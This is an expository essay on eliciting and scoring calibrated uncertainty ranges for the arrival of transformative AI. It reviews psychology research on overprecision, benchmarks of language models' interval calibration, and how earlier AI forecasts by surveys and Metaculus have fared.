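# Eliciting calibrated uncertainty ranges for the arrival of transformative AI

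## What a range for an AI arrival date says, and when it is calibrated

Forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive usually give a range of years and the probability that the arrival will fall within it, because a single year would hide how little anyone knows about the date. Elicitation means getting such ranges from people by careful questioning, and it borrows most of its methods from psychology, weather forecasting and decision analysis. Forecasters in those fields usually find out fairly soon whether a range contained the true answer, but with AI they may have to wait decades.

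A recent survey shows the parts of such a forecast. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its standing panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and experienced forecasters about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most human intellectual work. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that a majority of the panel would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the median expert gave a 25% chance that it happens by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065.

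Each of those three years is a *quantile*, a value that the outcome has a given probability of falling below. The 25% quantile is 2039, the 50% quantile (the median) is 2050, and the 75% quantile is 2065. Any two quantiles make a range. The range from 2039 to 2065 is a 50% range, since 75 minus 25 is 50. An 80% range normally runs from the 10% quantile to the 90% quantile.

All three years carry an "if", however, and a reader who wants the plain probability of arrival has to multiply each figure by 80%. (This treats the panel's medians as one person's answers, which is near enough for illustration.)

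| By | Probability, if AGI comes before 2100 | Probability outright |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The right-hand column gives four points on a *cumulative curve*, which plots the probability that arrival has happened by each year. If the curve rises evenly between 2050 and 2065, it crosses 50% at about 2057, so the outright median is about seven years later than the headline figure. The range from 2039 to 2065 now holds only 40% of the probability. The curve reaches only 80% by 2100. The remaining 20% is the probability of "not by 2100", which covers arrival in the next century, arrival much later, and no arrival at all.

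A range for an arrival date describes how unsure a person is of the date. It is easily confused with a survey's margin of error, which describes how precisely the survey measured the average answer. Surveying more people shrinks only the margin of error. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, and its large sample measured the average answer more precisely than the previous year's survey had, but the researchers themselves were no surer of the date.

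### Arrival of what

A range of years for AI's arrival is only meaningful if "arrival" is defined. The broadest of the usual terms is *transformative AI*. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) defines it as AI that brings about a change at least as great as the agricultural or industrial revolution. The definition concerns effects, so a system could meet it while lacking many human abilities, for instance by greatly speeding up science. Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker for which Karnofsky was writing, later found that most people who encountered the definition misunderstood it, perhaps because the phrase "fourth industrial revolution" is so often used loosely.

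Surveys need definitions that are easier to check, and Grace and colleagues used two. *High-level machine intelligence* (HLMI) exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *Full automation of labour* (FAOL) exists when they can do the same for every occupation. Both definitions concern what machines could do, whether or not anyone uses them. The combined forecast reached a 50% probability in 2047 for HLMI and in 2116 for FAOL, although one would expect the two dates to be close because an occupation looks like a bundle of tasks.

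*AGI* has no settled test. The Forecasting Research Institute's version requires a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile, by the standards of 2025, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much as the human labour. This definition is looser than HLMI because it leaves out physical work and allows a higher cost, but stricter because it compares the system with an unusually good worker. A footnote to the same results describes the threshold differently, as beating the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks.

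Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts, uses another definition of AGI. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reports that in February 2026 Metaculus forecasters gave AGI a 25% chance by 2029 and 50% by 2033. It also calls the definition too strict, because it includes robotics, and too loose, because a system could meet it without being able to carry out long projects or have new scientific ideas. Since the definitions differ, comparing Metaculus's 2033 with the panel's 2050 doesn't show which group expects faster progress.

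Some forecasts differ because the forecasters have different stages in mind. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models largely drafted under human direction, distinguishes between when a capability first exists, when it is widely used, and when it has measurable effects on society. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no great effect on jobs before 2045 may both be right.

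### Calibration belongs to a set of answers

If the definition is fixed and a forecaster offers an 80% range, the standard test of the 80% is whether the forecaster is calibrated. *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976) defines a person as *calibrated* if, over the long run, the proportion of statements that prove true equals the probability the person assigned to them. A single false statement given a probability of 0.7 doesn't show that the judgement was bad, but if only 25 of 10,000 independent statements given 0.7 are true, the judgements were badly wrong. The corresponding measure for ranges is the *hit rate*, the share of stated ranges that contain the true value, which is 80% for calibrated 80% ranges.

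Suppose that in 2000 three forecasters, Ada, Ben and Cara, each give 80% ranges for the opening dates of ten engineering projects.

| Project | Opened | Ada | Ben | Cara |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge | 2011 | 2008–2016 | 2010–2014 | 2004–2012 |
| Road tunnel | 2017 | 2012–2020 | 2014–2018 | 2008–2016, miss |
| Dam | 2013 | 2010–2018 | 2012–2016 | 2006–2014 |
| Airport | 2019 | 2014–2022 | 2016–2020 | 2010–2018, miss |
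| Metro line | 2014 | 2011–2019 | 2013–2017 | 2007–2015 |
| Power station | 2020 | 2013–2021 | 2015–2019, miss | 2009–2017, miss |
| Harbour | 2010 | 2009–2017 | 2011–2015, miss | 2005–2013 |
| Railway | 2022 | 2015–2023 | 2017–2021, miss | 2011–2019, miss |
| Canal | 2011 | 2012–2020, miss | 2014–2018, miss | 2008–2016 |
| Telescope | 2019 | 2010–2018, miss | 2012–2016, miss | 2006–2014, miss |
| Hits | | 8 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 |

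Eight of Ada's ten ranges hit, which is the rate she said to expect. If all ten had hit, we might begin to suspect that she was making them wider than she needed to. Nobody could have learned this from a single row. All three forecasters hit on the bridge and missed on the telescope, so we have to compare results across all ten rows to tell Ada from Ben.

A single outcome is weak evidence of whether a forecaster is calibrated. Suppose a forecaster is equally likely to be like Ada, whose 80% ranges hit 80% of the time, or like Ben, whose 80% ranges hit half the time. One hit raises the probability that the forecaster is calibrated from 50% to 62%, and one miss lowers it to 29%. Ten independent outcomes are stronger evidence, because a calibrated forecaster will score five hits or fewer only about 3% of the time, whereas a forecaster like Ben will do so about 62% of the time.

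An arrival date for AI supplies only one row of such a table, however many people give ranges for it. If AGI on some definition arrives in 2045, every range that includes 2045 hits and every other range misses. A thousand experts might have a combined hit rate of 95% or 5%, but either figure would be weak evidence of how well any of them judge their own uncertainty, because all the ranges were scored against one event. Lichtenstein and colleagues warned of serious biases in studies that put only a few questions to many people, and a study of AI arrival dates is the extreme case, with one question.

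### Too narrow, or in the wrong place

Ben and Cara have the same hit rate, but their ranges are wrong in different ways. Ben's ranges have the same midpoints as Ada's but are half as wide. Two projects opened before his ranges began, and three opened after they ended. Cara's ranges are as wide as Ada's, but each is four years too early, and all five of the projects she missed opened after her ranges ended.

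Ben's ranges show *overprecision*, meaning that they are too narrow for what he knows. Moore and Healy (2008), in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, describe it as a distribution of belief narrower than reality warrants. They distinguish it from overestimation, such as expecting a higher quiz score than one gets, where the middle of the distribution is wrong. Psychologists find overprecision far more often than its opposite, so most attempts to improve ranges try to widen them. Widening is the right remedy for Ben, whereas Cara needs to move her ranges four years later. She could match Ada's hit rate by widening them around the same midpoints, but they would have to span fourteen years instead of eight and would still be centred on the wrong dates.

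You can't tell from a hit rate whether a forecaster's ranges are in the wrong place or too narrow, so it helps to check each end separately. Over many questions, the true value should fall below a calibrated forecaster's 10% quantile about one time in ten, and above the 90% quantile about as often. Misses mostly at one end suggest that the ranges are too low or too high, while too many misses at both ends suggest that they are too narrow. Many forecasters will have some of both faults. For example, someone who expects fast AI progress with more confidence than the evidence supports will give a range that is too early and too narrow.

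A forecast's *sharpness* is how narrow its range is, and a wider range gives its user less information. Pal (2009), in *On a conjectured sharpness principle for probabilistic forecasting with calibration*, follows the statisticians Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery in treating sharpness as a property of the forecasts alone, and calibration as a joint property of the forecasts and the outcomes. One can therefore measure the sharpness of an AI forecast today, but not yet its calibration.

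Sharpness and calibration are each worth little alone. Ben is sharper than Ada, but he is poorly calibrated, so nobody should rely on his ranges. A forecaster could also get a hit rate of exactly 80% by answering "between 2000 and 3000" for eight of the ten projects and naming a decade in the Middle Ages for the other two, but those ranges would be useless. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) sets out the usual aim, which is the sharpest forecast that is still calibrated. For arrival dates, that rules out both a confident five-year window and a range covering every future year, unless the forecaster knows enough to justify the first or little enough to justify the second.

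### A date that comes once

People who have to prepare for advanced AI need the ends of the range more than its middle. *Broad Timelines* (Forethought, March 2026), an essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, illustrates this with a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo's median date for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks is 2030, and his 80% range runs from 2027 to after 2050. His forecast gives a 28% chance that this AI arrives in the current American presidential term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after and 24% later. A government that planned only for the most likely term would have about a two in three chance of planning for the wrong one.

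The early end of the range matters for deciding whether safeguards and emergency plans have to be ready soon. The late end matters for deciding whether to found a research field, train students or begin a doctorate, all of which take years to become useful. Sarma and colleagues weigh the danger of using powerful systems without safeguards against the harms of acting too early, which are diverting money and attention from present problems and making hasty rules that favour the largest companies. A 10% quantile that is too late, say 2035 when it should be 2029, makes urgent work look optional, and a 90% quantile that is too early makes slow work look futile. A range that is too narrow can contain both errors.

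Experience does little to correct forecasts of when AGI will arrive. A weather forecaster who gives an 80% chance of rain can check the result the next day, and can repeat this several hundred times a year. AGI, as Sarma and colleagues point out, is a one-time event that has not occurred, so no forecaster has a record of predicting it. Ord thinks the uncertainty probably won't lift until the events are upon us, when only the bluntest responses will be left. He also expects that people will have trouble saying when their own preferred threshold was crossed, much as hikers climbing through thickening mist cannot say at which step they entered the cloud. The Forecasting Research Institute's question partly avoids this difficulty by making arrival depend on the agreement of a majority of its panel, but each panelist must still judge when the threshold has been crossed.

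## Evidence that stated ranges are too narrow, and why

Nobody can yet score a range for the arrival of AGI, so the evidence about people's ranges comes from questions whose answers the researchers knew or would soon learn. Psychologists have tested people on such questions since the 1960s. In nearly all of these tests, the true value fell outside the ranges far more often than people's stated confidence implied, although a few groups of professionals did well.

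### Facts and short-range forecasts

*A progress report on the training of probability assessors* (Alpert and Raiffa, 1969) describes the best-known early experiment. The subjects, mostly students at Harvard Business School, gave five quantiles for each of ten unknown quantities, such as the proportion of their group who preferred bourbon to scotch. Their 50% ranges, from the 25% quantile to the 75% quantile, contained the true value only about a third of the time.

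The outer quantiles were worse. Alpert and Raiffa described the low and high ends in four different ways to different subjects, and Lichtenstein and colleagues tabulate the results:

| Ends that the subjects gave | Misses if calibrated | Actual misses |
|---|---|---|
| 1% and 99% quantiles | 2% | 46% |
| 0.1% and 99.9% quantiles | 0.2% | 40% |
| "Minimum" and "maximum" | no figure | 47% |
| "Astonishingly low" and "astonishingly high" | no figure | 38% |

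A 99.8% range should miss a tenth as often as a 98% range, but the two missed almost equally often. The subjects seem to have picked low and high numbers that felt extreme, without working out how extreme the question required them to be.

The blog post *An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50 subjective probability ranges* (2025) calculates that a 50% range that contains the true value only 33% of the time needs to be 1.56 times as wide to be calibrated, if the errors follow a bell curve. By the same arithmetic, a 98% range that contains the true value 54% of the time needs to be about 3.1 times as wide. No single multiplier would therefore have corrected these forecasts, because the subjects' outer quantiles were much further off than their inner ones.

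Soll and Klayman (2004), in *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, compared the width of people's ranges with the accuracy of what they knew. For example, they asked people to give a range for the year of the first hot-air balloon flight. The ranges were sometimes only 40% as wide as calibration required. On a bell curve, an 80% range that narrow would contain the true answer about 39% of the time. People were much less overconfident when they chose between two possible answers, which suggests that something about producing a range increases overconfidence.

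Low hit rates don't always come from narrowness alone. In *Fermian guesstimation can boost the wisdom-of-the-inner-crowd*, an experiment on estimating unfamiliar quantities, people's 90% ranges contained the true value only 30% to 35% of the time. On most of the questions they missed, the whole range was above the true value, so their ranges were too high as well as too narrow.

A shortage of information doesn't explain the misses either. In an experiment by Brown (1973), reviewed by Lichtenstein and colleagues, 31 people forecast 14 quantities, given past figures for each. To predict the consumer price index for December 1970, for example, they had its value for every quarter from March 1962 to June 1970. The true values still fell outside their 98% ranges 42% of the time. On 11 of the 14 questions, a range from the lowest to the highest past value would have contained the true value.

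### Professionals in their own fields

McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv (2008), in *Overconfidence in interval estimates: What does expertise buy you?*, tested whether experts give better ranges than novices. They asked 43 information technology professionals and 92 students at the University of California, San Diego, for 90% ranges on 20 facts about the technology industry and 20 about the university, so each group was expert on one half of the questions and novice on the other. The researchers told participants to expect about four of their 40 ranges to miss the correct answer.

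On questions that asked for a percentage, the experts hit 44% of the time and the novices 41%, a difference that could easily be chance. The experts' midpoints were closer to the truth, which would have raised their hit rate, but their ranges were also narrower, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. On questions that asked for a quantity, such as the number of undergraduates, the experts did somewhat better, hitting 43% of the time compared with 36% for the novices. Their midpoints were again closer, but their ranges were no narrower. McKenzie and colleagues suspect that the students could not make their ranges wide enough for the technology industry's very large figures, which averaged 27 billion, compared with 12,000 for the university's.

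They then asked another 136 students to guess the hit rates on the percentage questions. These students expected 48% for novices, which was not far off, but 75% for experts. People who read an AI researcher's range may make the same mistake. The researcher probably has a better idea than a layperson of where the middle of the range should be, but that is no reason to trust the stated 80% or 90% confidence.

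Field studies of professionals have found similar figures. McKenzie and colleagues cite Russo and Schoemaker (1992), who asked people in advertising, petroleum and money management about their own industries and found that 90% and 95% ranges typically contained the true value 40% to 60% of the time. They also cite Önkal and colleagues (2003), who studied currency forecasts one day and one week ahead. The 90% ranges of both professionals and well-informed novices hit between 40% and 56% of the time. A group of auditors did much better when estimating the balances in financial statements. Their 98% ranges hit 93% of the time, and their 50% and 80% ranges were, if anything, too wide. But the experimenters had trained the auditors in detail and let them revise their answers, so their profession may explain little of their success.

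Some weather forecasters give well-calibrated ranges without such help. Lichtenstein and colleagues review two studies by Murphy and Winkler in which forecasters' 50% ranges for the next day's highest temperature contained the actual value 45% and 54% of the time. Staël von Holstein (1971) asked other forecasters about temperatures up to five days ahead and about total rainfall, and their ranges contained the actual value only 27% of the time. Lichtenstein and colleagues could not tell whether the good results came from training, daily experience, the instructions or the ease of predicting tomorrow's temperature.

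Ranges are probably also more overconfident for events further in the future. The same review describes a simulation in which 32 graduate students ran a factory's production schedule and forecast events one, two or three simulated days ahead. Outcomes should have fallen outside their extreme quantiles 2% of the time, but did so 7% of the time at one day, 24% at two days and 32% at three. This trend is discouraging for forecasts of transformative AI, though a three-day game is too different from thirty years of AI research to extrapolate the rates.

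Statistical models that forecast energy use produce ranges that contain the outcome nearly as often as stated. *Forecasting Daily Household Electricity Demand in a Hot-Arid City* (2026) compared many such models' forecasts a week ahead. The best models' 80% ranges contained actual demand close to 80% of the time, while the overconfident models' ranges did so 71% to 74% of the time. *t₀* (2026), which presents a general time-series forecasting model, reports ranges that contained the outcome about two percentage points less often than stated across 97 tasks. Electricity demand provides a new outcome every day, so modelers can compare thousands of ranges with the results and correct them.

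### Why ranges come out narrow

Psychologists have proposed several causes, and more than one may apply to the same person. One is that people base a range on the few examples that come to mind, and treat those examples as if they were everything that could happen. *The samplr package*, which describes software for modelling judgement, attributes to Juslin, Winman and Hansson a version of this idea in which people draw a fixed number of mental samples and then stop.

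A simple calculation shows how large the effect could be. Suppose someone thinks of four possible values, drawn at random from a distribution that correctly reflects what they know, and gives the lowest and highest as the ends of the range. The four draws divide the distribution into five parts, each holding a fifth of the probability on average. Three of those parts lie between the lowest and highest draws, so the range covers three fifths of the distribution on average. In general, the range of *n* draws covers an average of (*n* − 1)/(*n* + 1) of the distribution. Reaching 80% takes nine draws and reaching 90% takes nineteen, which is more than most people would think of before answering.

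This account fits several of the findings. Someone with four examples in mind has no more extreme values to draw on when asked for a 99% range instead of a 90% one, so the range barely changes. Experts would think of values closer to the truth, but if they thought of no more values than novices do, their ranges would still cover only three fifths of their own, tighter distribution. They would then have better midpoints and narrower ranges than novices but the same hit rate, as on McKenzie and colleagues' percentage questions.

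The account also predicts that people will do better when they are given a range and only have to judge how likely it is to contain the true value. If a range holds 60% of the distribution, then on average 60% of the examples that come to mind will fall inside it, however few there are. *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler*, which develops a model of this kind, lists studies that found strong overconfidence in the ranges people produced and little or none in their judgements of ranges they were given.

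However, the examples people remember are unlikely to be random draws. A person asked about AI might recall four published forecasts whose authors had all read one another. The span of those four would probably cover less than three fifths of the possibilities, and a fifth forecast from the same group would add little.

A second proposed cause is anchoring. In Lichtenstein and colleagues' account, which follows Tversky, Kahneman and Slovic, a person first thinks of the most likely value and then moves down and up from it to find the ends of the range, but doesn't move far enough because the best guess influences them too strongly. Pitz (1974) found signs of this influence when he had six people divide their uncertainty into three equally likely parts and, a few days later, offered them bets on the parts. They strongly preferred to bet on the middle part, though they had judged all three equally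 likely.

In an experiment by Selvidge (1975), subjects who gave their 25%, 50% and 75% quantiles before the extreme ones had 8% of true values outside their 98% ranges, against 16% for those who gave the extremes first. If anchoring were the main reason ranges are too narrow, starting from the middle should have produced worse results. Perhaps stating the 25% and 75% quantiles had already drawn subjects some way from their best guess. Either way, a simple pull towards the centre cannot be the whole explanation.

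Random error in setting the ends of a range can also lower the hit rate, even for someone whose ranges have the right width on average. Suppose a forecaster's 80% ranges should all have the same width, but half of them are 50% too narrow and the other half are 50% too wide. If outcomes follow a bell curve, the narrow ranges hit 48% of the time and the wide ones 95%, which averages 71%. Narrowing a range loses more hits than widening it gains, because outcomes are densest near the middle. So some apparent overprecision may be inconsistency. But errors this large lower the hit rate by only nine percentage points, and the usual shortfall is several times that. Soll and Klayman accounted for this variability and concluded that the main cause was ranges that were systematically too narrow.

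The last proposed cause is that people treat a range as a message to somebody who has to use it, and give up some accuracy to make it informative (Yaniv and Foster, 1997, *Precision and accuracy of judgmental estimation*). McKenzie and colleagues give the example of a house that sells for $525,000. One estimator had said $480,000 to $520,000, which excluded the price, and another had said $200,000 to $800,000, which included it. Many buyers would still consider the narrower estimate better.

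### Whether it is a real bias

The philosophers Kevin Dorst and Matthew Mandelkern argue in the essay *The case for overconfidence is overstated* that people who give narrow ranges may be sensibly trying to be informative, rather than being overconfident. They hold that people who seem to be giving 90% ranges are really giving guesses, which balance the chance of being right against the number of alternatives they rule out. How people strike that balance depends on the question. Asked what range the population of the United Kingdom falls in, a person has a reason to narrow the answer, because "60 to 80 million" rules out more than "50 to 100 million". That reason disappears if the question is which number they are 95% sure the population exceeds, because "60 million" and "50 million" are each a single complete answer and so equally informative.

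Dorst and Mandelkern use the theory to explain three odd results. In one study, people's 99% ranges were statistically indistinguishable in width from their 75% ranges. In another, people who had just given ten 90% ranges estimated that only about six of them were right. In a third, people's 80% ranges contained the true answer 39% of the time when they stated the range directly, but 57% of the time when they gave the low and high numbers in separate questions. Dorst and Mandelkern also simulated people whose beliefs were perfectly calibrated but who answered with informative guesses, and the simulated ranges were far too narrow.

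The second and third results also show how much the theory leaves unexplained. People who think that six of their ten ranges are right have understood that these are not 90% ranges, but their actual hit rate is usually even lower. According to McKenzie and colleagues, people's estimates of their own hits consistently fall between the stated confidence and the true hit rate. Asking separate questions removed 18 points of a 41-point shortfall, but the other 23 points remained when the pressure to be informative had supposedly gone. Albert Mannes and Don Moore also concluded that overprecision comes at least partly from excessive certainty, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *People Are Overly Confident in Their Own Knowledge, Despite Errors*.

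Guessing may not be reasonable when somebody has expressly asked for a 90% range. One reader of the essay objected that people don't need to use 90% ranges in daily life, only to widen their answer when a researcher asks for one, and Dorst largely accepted the point. Another reader would call narrow ranges irrational if people understood the request and earned more for being calibrated. Dorst answered that most experiments offer no such reward, since it is hard to design one that makes an honest range the best answer, and that a habit which usually serves people well may not be worth changing for the small sums an experimenter pays. That is a fair defence of the people in the experiments, but it is less help to anyone who has to act on a range. An official who plans around "80% between 2030 and 2045" will be surprised just as often whether the forecaster was overconfident or was trying to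 be useful.

Dorst and Mandelkern also say that people would have to widen their intuitive ranges by a factor of 5 to 17 for them to contain the right answer 90% of the time, and that this would make the ranges useless for everyday purposes. But even the narrowest of Soll and Klayman's ranges needed widening by a factor of only 2.5. And a very wide range for the arrival of AI could still be useful, because a planner may need to know that neither 2030 nor 2070 can be ruled out.

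Moore, Carter and Yang (2015) raise a different challenge in *Wide of the mark*. A low hit rate on questions of fact can't show directly that a person's distribution is too narrow, because nobody knows what distribution their knowledge would justify. They therefore asked people about chance events with known probabilities, including a quincunx, a board of pegs that scatters falling balls, so that they could compare the stated distributions with the correct ones. People's distributions were "systematically too wide", the opposite of what overprecision would predict.

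The finding shows that people don't always underestimate spread. But the misses in other studies still stand, and the finding may not carry over to dates. With a quincunx, the uncertainty comes from how the balls fall, and people have no private theory of where the next one will land. With most questions of fact or history, and with the arrival of AI, the uncertainty comes from what forecasters don't know, and they can trust a mistaken theory too much. Moore and colleagues found that the excess width shrank when they described the uncertainty as a lack of knowledge instead of as chance, and that it also shrank with experience.

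### Language models give narrow ranges too

Language models, which people increasingly ask for forecasts, also give ranges that are too narrow. In *QuantSightBench*, Qin and Andriushchenko (2026) gave eleven models 1,000 questions about quantities in the news between September 2025 and January 2026, such as the year's shortfall in the supply of silver. The models could search a collection of earlier articles before giving a 90% range. The best model's ranges contained the true value 79% of the time (Gemini 3.1 Pro), and the worst model's did so 62% of the time (DeepSeek v3.2). These rates are higher than most human ones, but no people answered the same questions, so the comparison is weak evidence about who is better calibrated. Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company, which gives some reason to expect later releases to come closer to 90%.

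The models gave wider ranges where their estimates were less accurate, so they had some sense of when they were likely to be wrong, but the ranges were still too narrow. Most models' ranges contained the answer more than 80% of the time when it lay between 1 and 10, but less than 65% of the time when it was above 100,000. McKenzie and colleagues' students similarly struggled with technology industry figures in the billions. When the instructions asked for a range without mentioning 90%, the share of GPT-5.4's ranges that contained the answer fell from 75% to 68%.

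Other tests found much larger shortfalls. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (Hobor, Brcic and colleagues, 2026) asked eleven models for 400 population statistics, such as the percentage of Germans who are extremely conscientious. The models' 95% ranges contained the true value between 9% and 44% of the time. The figure for Claude Opus 4.5 was about 43%, compared with 65% to 73% for its 90% ranges in Qin and Andriushchenko's test. The wording may explain part of the gap. At least some of the questions asked for a "95% confidence interval", which in a survey usually means the margin of error. A model that read it that way would give a range far narrower than its real uncertainty about the answer. *OpenEstimate* (2025) tested models on 178 similar statistics and found that their estimates were often no better than estimates made from a handful of real observations, and frequently worse.

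*LLMs are Overconfident* (2025), by Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, tested small and now dated models on order-of-magnitude estimates, such as the number of pennies needed to cover Pennsylvania. The models' 99% ranges contained the right answer about 65% of the time. GPT-4o mini's ranges contained it 63% of the time when the model was asked for 90% confidence and 64% when asked for 99%, so, as with Alpert and Raiffa's students, asking for more confidence made hardly any difference. Epstein and colleagues suggest that on each attempt a model draws on only part of its full distribution and treats that part as the whole, which closely resembles the small-sample account of human ranges. When they instead built 90% ranges from the probabilities GPT-4o mini assigned to each possible answer, those ranges contained the right answer 85% of the time. The model's internal probabilities thus reflected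 much more of its uncertainty than its stated ranges did, although 99% ranges built from them still contained the right answer only 90% of the time.

Letting a model reason for longer does not reliably make its ranges contain the true answer more often. In Qin and Andriushchenko's test, more reasoning raised Claude Opus 4.5's hit rate from 65% to 73%, but GPT-5.1 did slightly worse at the highest reasoning setting than at the middle one. Hobor and colleagues found that models gave wider ranges when they reasoned for longer, with no significant change in hit rate.

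## How ranges and forecasts about AI have fared

No range for the arrival of AGI can be checked yet, but many shorter-term forecasts about AI can. They concern test scores, company revenues and particular feats, and most looked less than six years ahead. When forecasters gave a set of ranges, the share that contained the outcome shows whether the ranges were wide enough. A best estimate shows only whether the forecast was close to the outcome. A single probability for a yes-or-no event shows neither, unless it is one point on a cumulative probability curve.

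### Were the ranges wide enough?

The best evidence about the width of forecasters' ranges comes from a survey by the AI Digest, a website about AI progress, which asked 421 people for forecasts about the end of 2025. Most respondents came from its newsletter and its followers on X. They were mainly junior, and half expected HLMI by 2030. On seven numerical questions they could add an 80% range, and 35–39% of those who answered each question did. Epoch AI, a research group that helped to analyse the survey, published how often the ranges contained the actual result.

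| Question, for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% ranges that hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |
| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | 2% | 0.625% | 73.0% |
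| Cybench (computer security) | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16bn | $30.4bn | 57.7% |

About 77% of all 906 ranges contained the outcome. (The OSWorld outcome was 66.3% when Epoch AI first wrote up the results, so that hit rate may rest on the older figure.) People usually do far worse in psychological experiments. In one, 80% ranges contained the right answer only 39% of the time. The forecasters had some advantages, though. They saw the current value of each quantity, they had to look only a year ahead, and those who chose to add a range may have been the more careful ones.

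However, the 906 ranges cover only seven outcomes, so they provide much less evidence than 906 separate tests would. If the seven questions were independent, the variation in hit rates between them would be compatible with a long-run average anywhere from about 67% to 87%. So these forecasters were probably not severely overprecise on questions of this kind, but they may have been slightly overprecise.

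The revenue question had the lowest hit rate, and forecasters' written reasons help explain why. Many had multiplied the current figure by two or three. The survey listed that figure as $4.7 billion, based on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, but by December the true total was about $6.4 billion. The low starting figure doesn't account for most of the miss, because even threefold growth from $6.4 billion gives only $19.2 billion, and revenue grew 4.8-fold in the year. A forecaster who allowed for uncertainty about the starting figure, but not about the growth rate, would still have given too narrow a range.

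Metaculus has scored a larger set of 88 numeric questions about AI, but its analysis doesn't include a hit rate. The analysis uses a relative of the *Brier score*, which is the squared gap between a stated probability and the result, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. For a numeric question, Metaculus applies the same calculation to the forecast probability that the answer lies below each possible value, then averages the results. The community's combined forecast scored 0.096, whereas spreading the probability evenly over the allowed values would have scored 0.172.

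The community therefore knew a good deal about where the answers would fall. But an even spread is easy to beat, and the score averages each forecast over the whole time a question was open, including the last weeks, when the answer may have been nearly known. A range can also score well if it is in the right place but too narrow.

Metaculus told a reader that the community had been overconfident on the numeric AI questions with the worst scores, which suggests that its ranges were too narrow. The site also computes a second forecast by giving more weight to users with good records and then making the result more extreme. This forecast beat the community's on 64 yes-or-no questions about AI, with a Brier score of 0.182 against 0.207, but did slightly worse on the numeric ones, at 0.103 against 0.096. According to Metaculus, making the forecasts more extreme had worsened the overconfidence,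 so an adjustment that improves probabilities can evidently harm ranges.

Individual forecasters rarely publish their own ranges and then score them. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, does so for five forecasts, most of them made for the Forecasting Research Institute's panel. Three outcomes fell inside Todd's ranges, and in the other two, progress was faster than the range allowed. The panel asks for 25% and 75% quantiles, and if those were the ends of Todd's ranges, three hits in five is about what a calibrated forecaster should expect. Two of the three hits are provisional because they concern the end of 2026.

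### Forecasts of particular feats

In the 2016 forerunner of Grace and colleagues' survey, 352 AI researchers forecast when 32 tasks, from folding laundry to writing a bestseller, would become feasible. Their answers gave the years by which each task was 10%, 50% and 90% likely to be feasible. Levermore (2023) compared the median answers with what AI could publicly do six and a half years later. A task counted as feasible if a leading laboratory could have done it within a year of trying, so Levermore scored the forecasts at five and a half years.

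| Researchers' probability by then | Tasks | Achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | 4 | 0 |
| 10% to 49% | 20 | 6 |
| 50% to 89% | 7 | 3 |
| 90% or more | 1 | 1 |

Levermore judged that ten of the tasks had been done, and estimated that the researchers had expected about nine. Their Brier score was 0.21. It would have worsened to 0.27 if every forecast date had been later by a factor of 1.5, to 0.29 if every date had been earlier by the same factor, and to 0.31 if the forecasts had been shuffled among the tasks. So the researchers had the general pace about right and had some idea of which tasks would come first.

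*Through a Glass Darkly*, an article in the magazine Asterisk, likewise concluded that the forecasts were "just right" overall. Both verdicts depend on debatable judgements about what counts as success. Levermore gave a 90% range of 7 to 15 for the number of tasks achieved, and did not count a high mark for a school essay as achieved, although language models were already writing such essays at the time.

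These results are much better evidence of whether the forecasts were too early or too late than of whether the ranges were wide enough. Only one of the 32 tasks had reached its 90% year, so for nearly all the others it was too early to tell whether the late end of the range was late enough. The early ends did well, since none of the four tasks that had yet to reach their 10% year had been achieved. One of those four, generating and proving theorems of the highest standard, had a 10% year of 2026 and a median of 2066. Todd reports that by October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of important open problems in mathematics. The task also requires AI to come up with the theorems, so it may not be fully met, but 2066 now looks decades too late.

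The scoring stopped in February 2023, and forecasts that cover later years have done worse. According to the blog Planned Obsolescence, the progress of language models in 2022 and 2023 surprised most experts. The clearest numbers come from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which had 169 participants, made up of experts and *superforecasters*, people with outstanding records in predicting world events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group assigned to results that AI later achieved.

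| What happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

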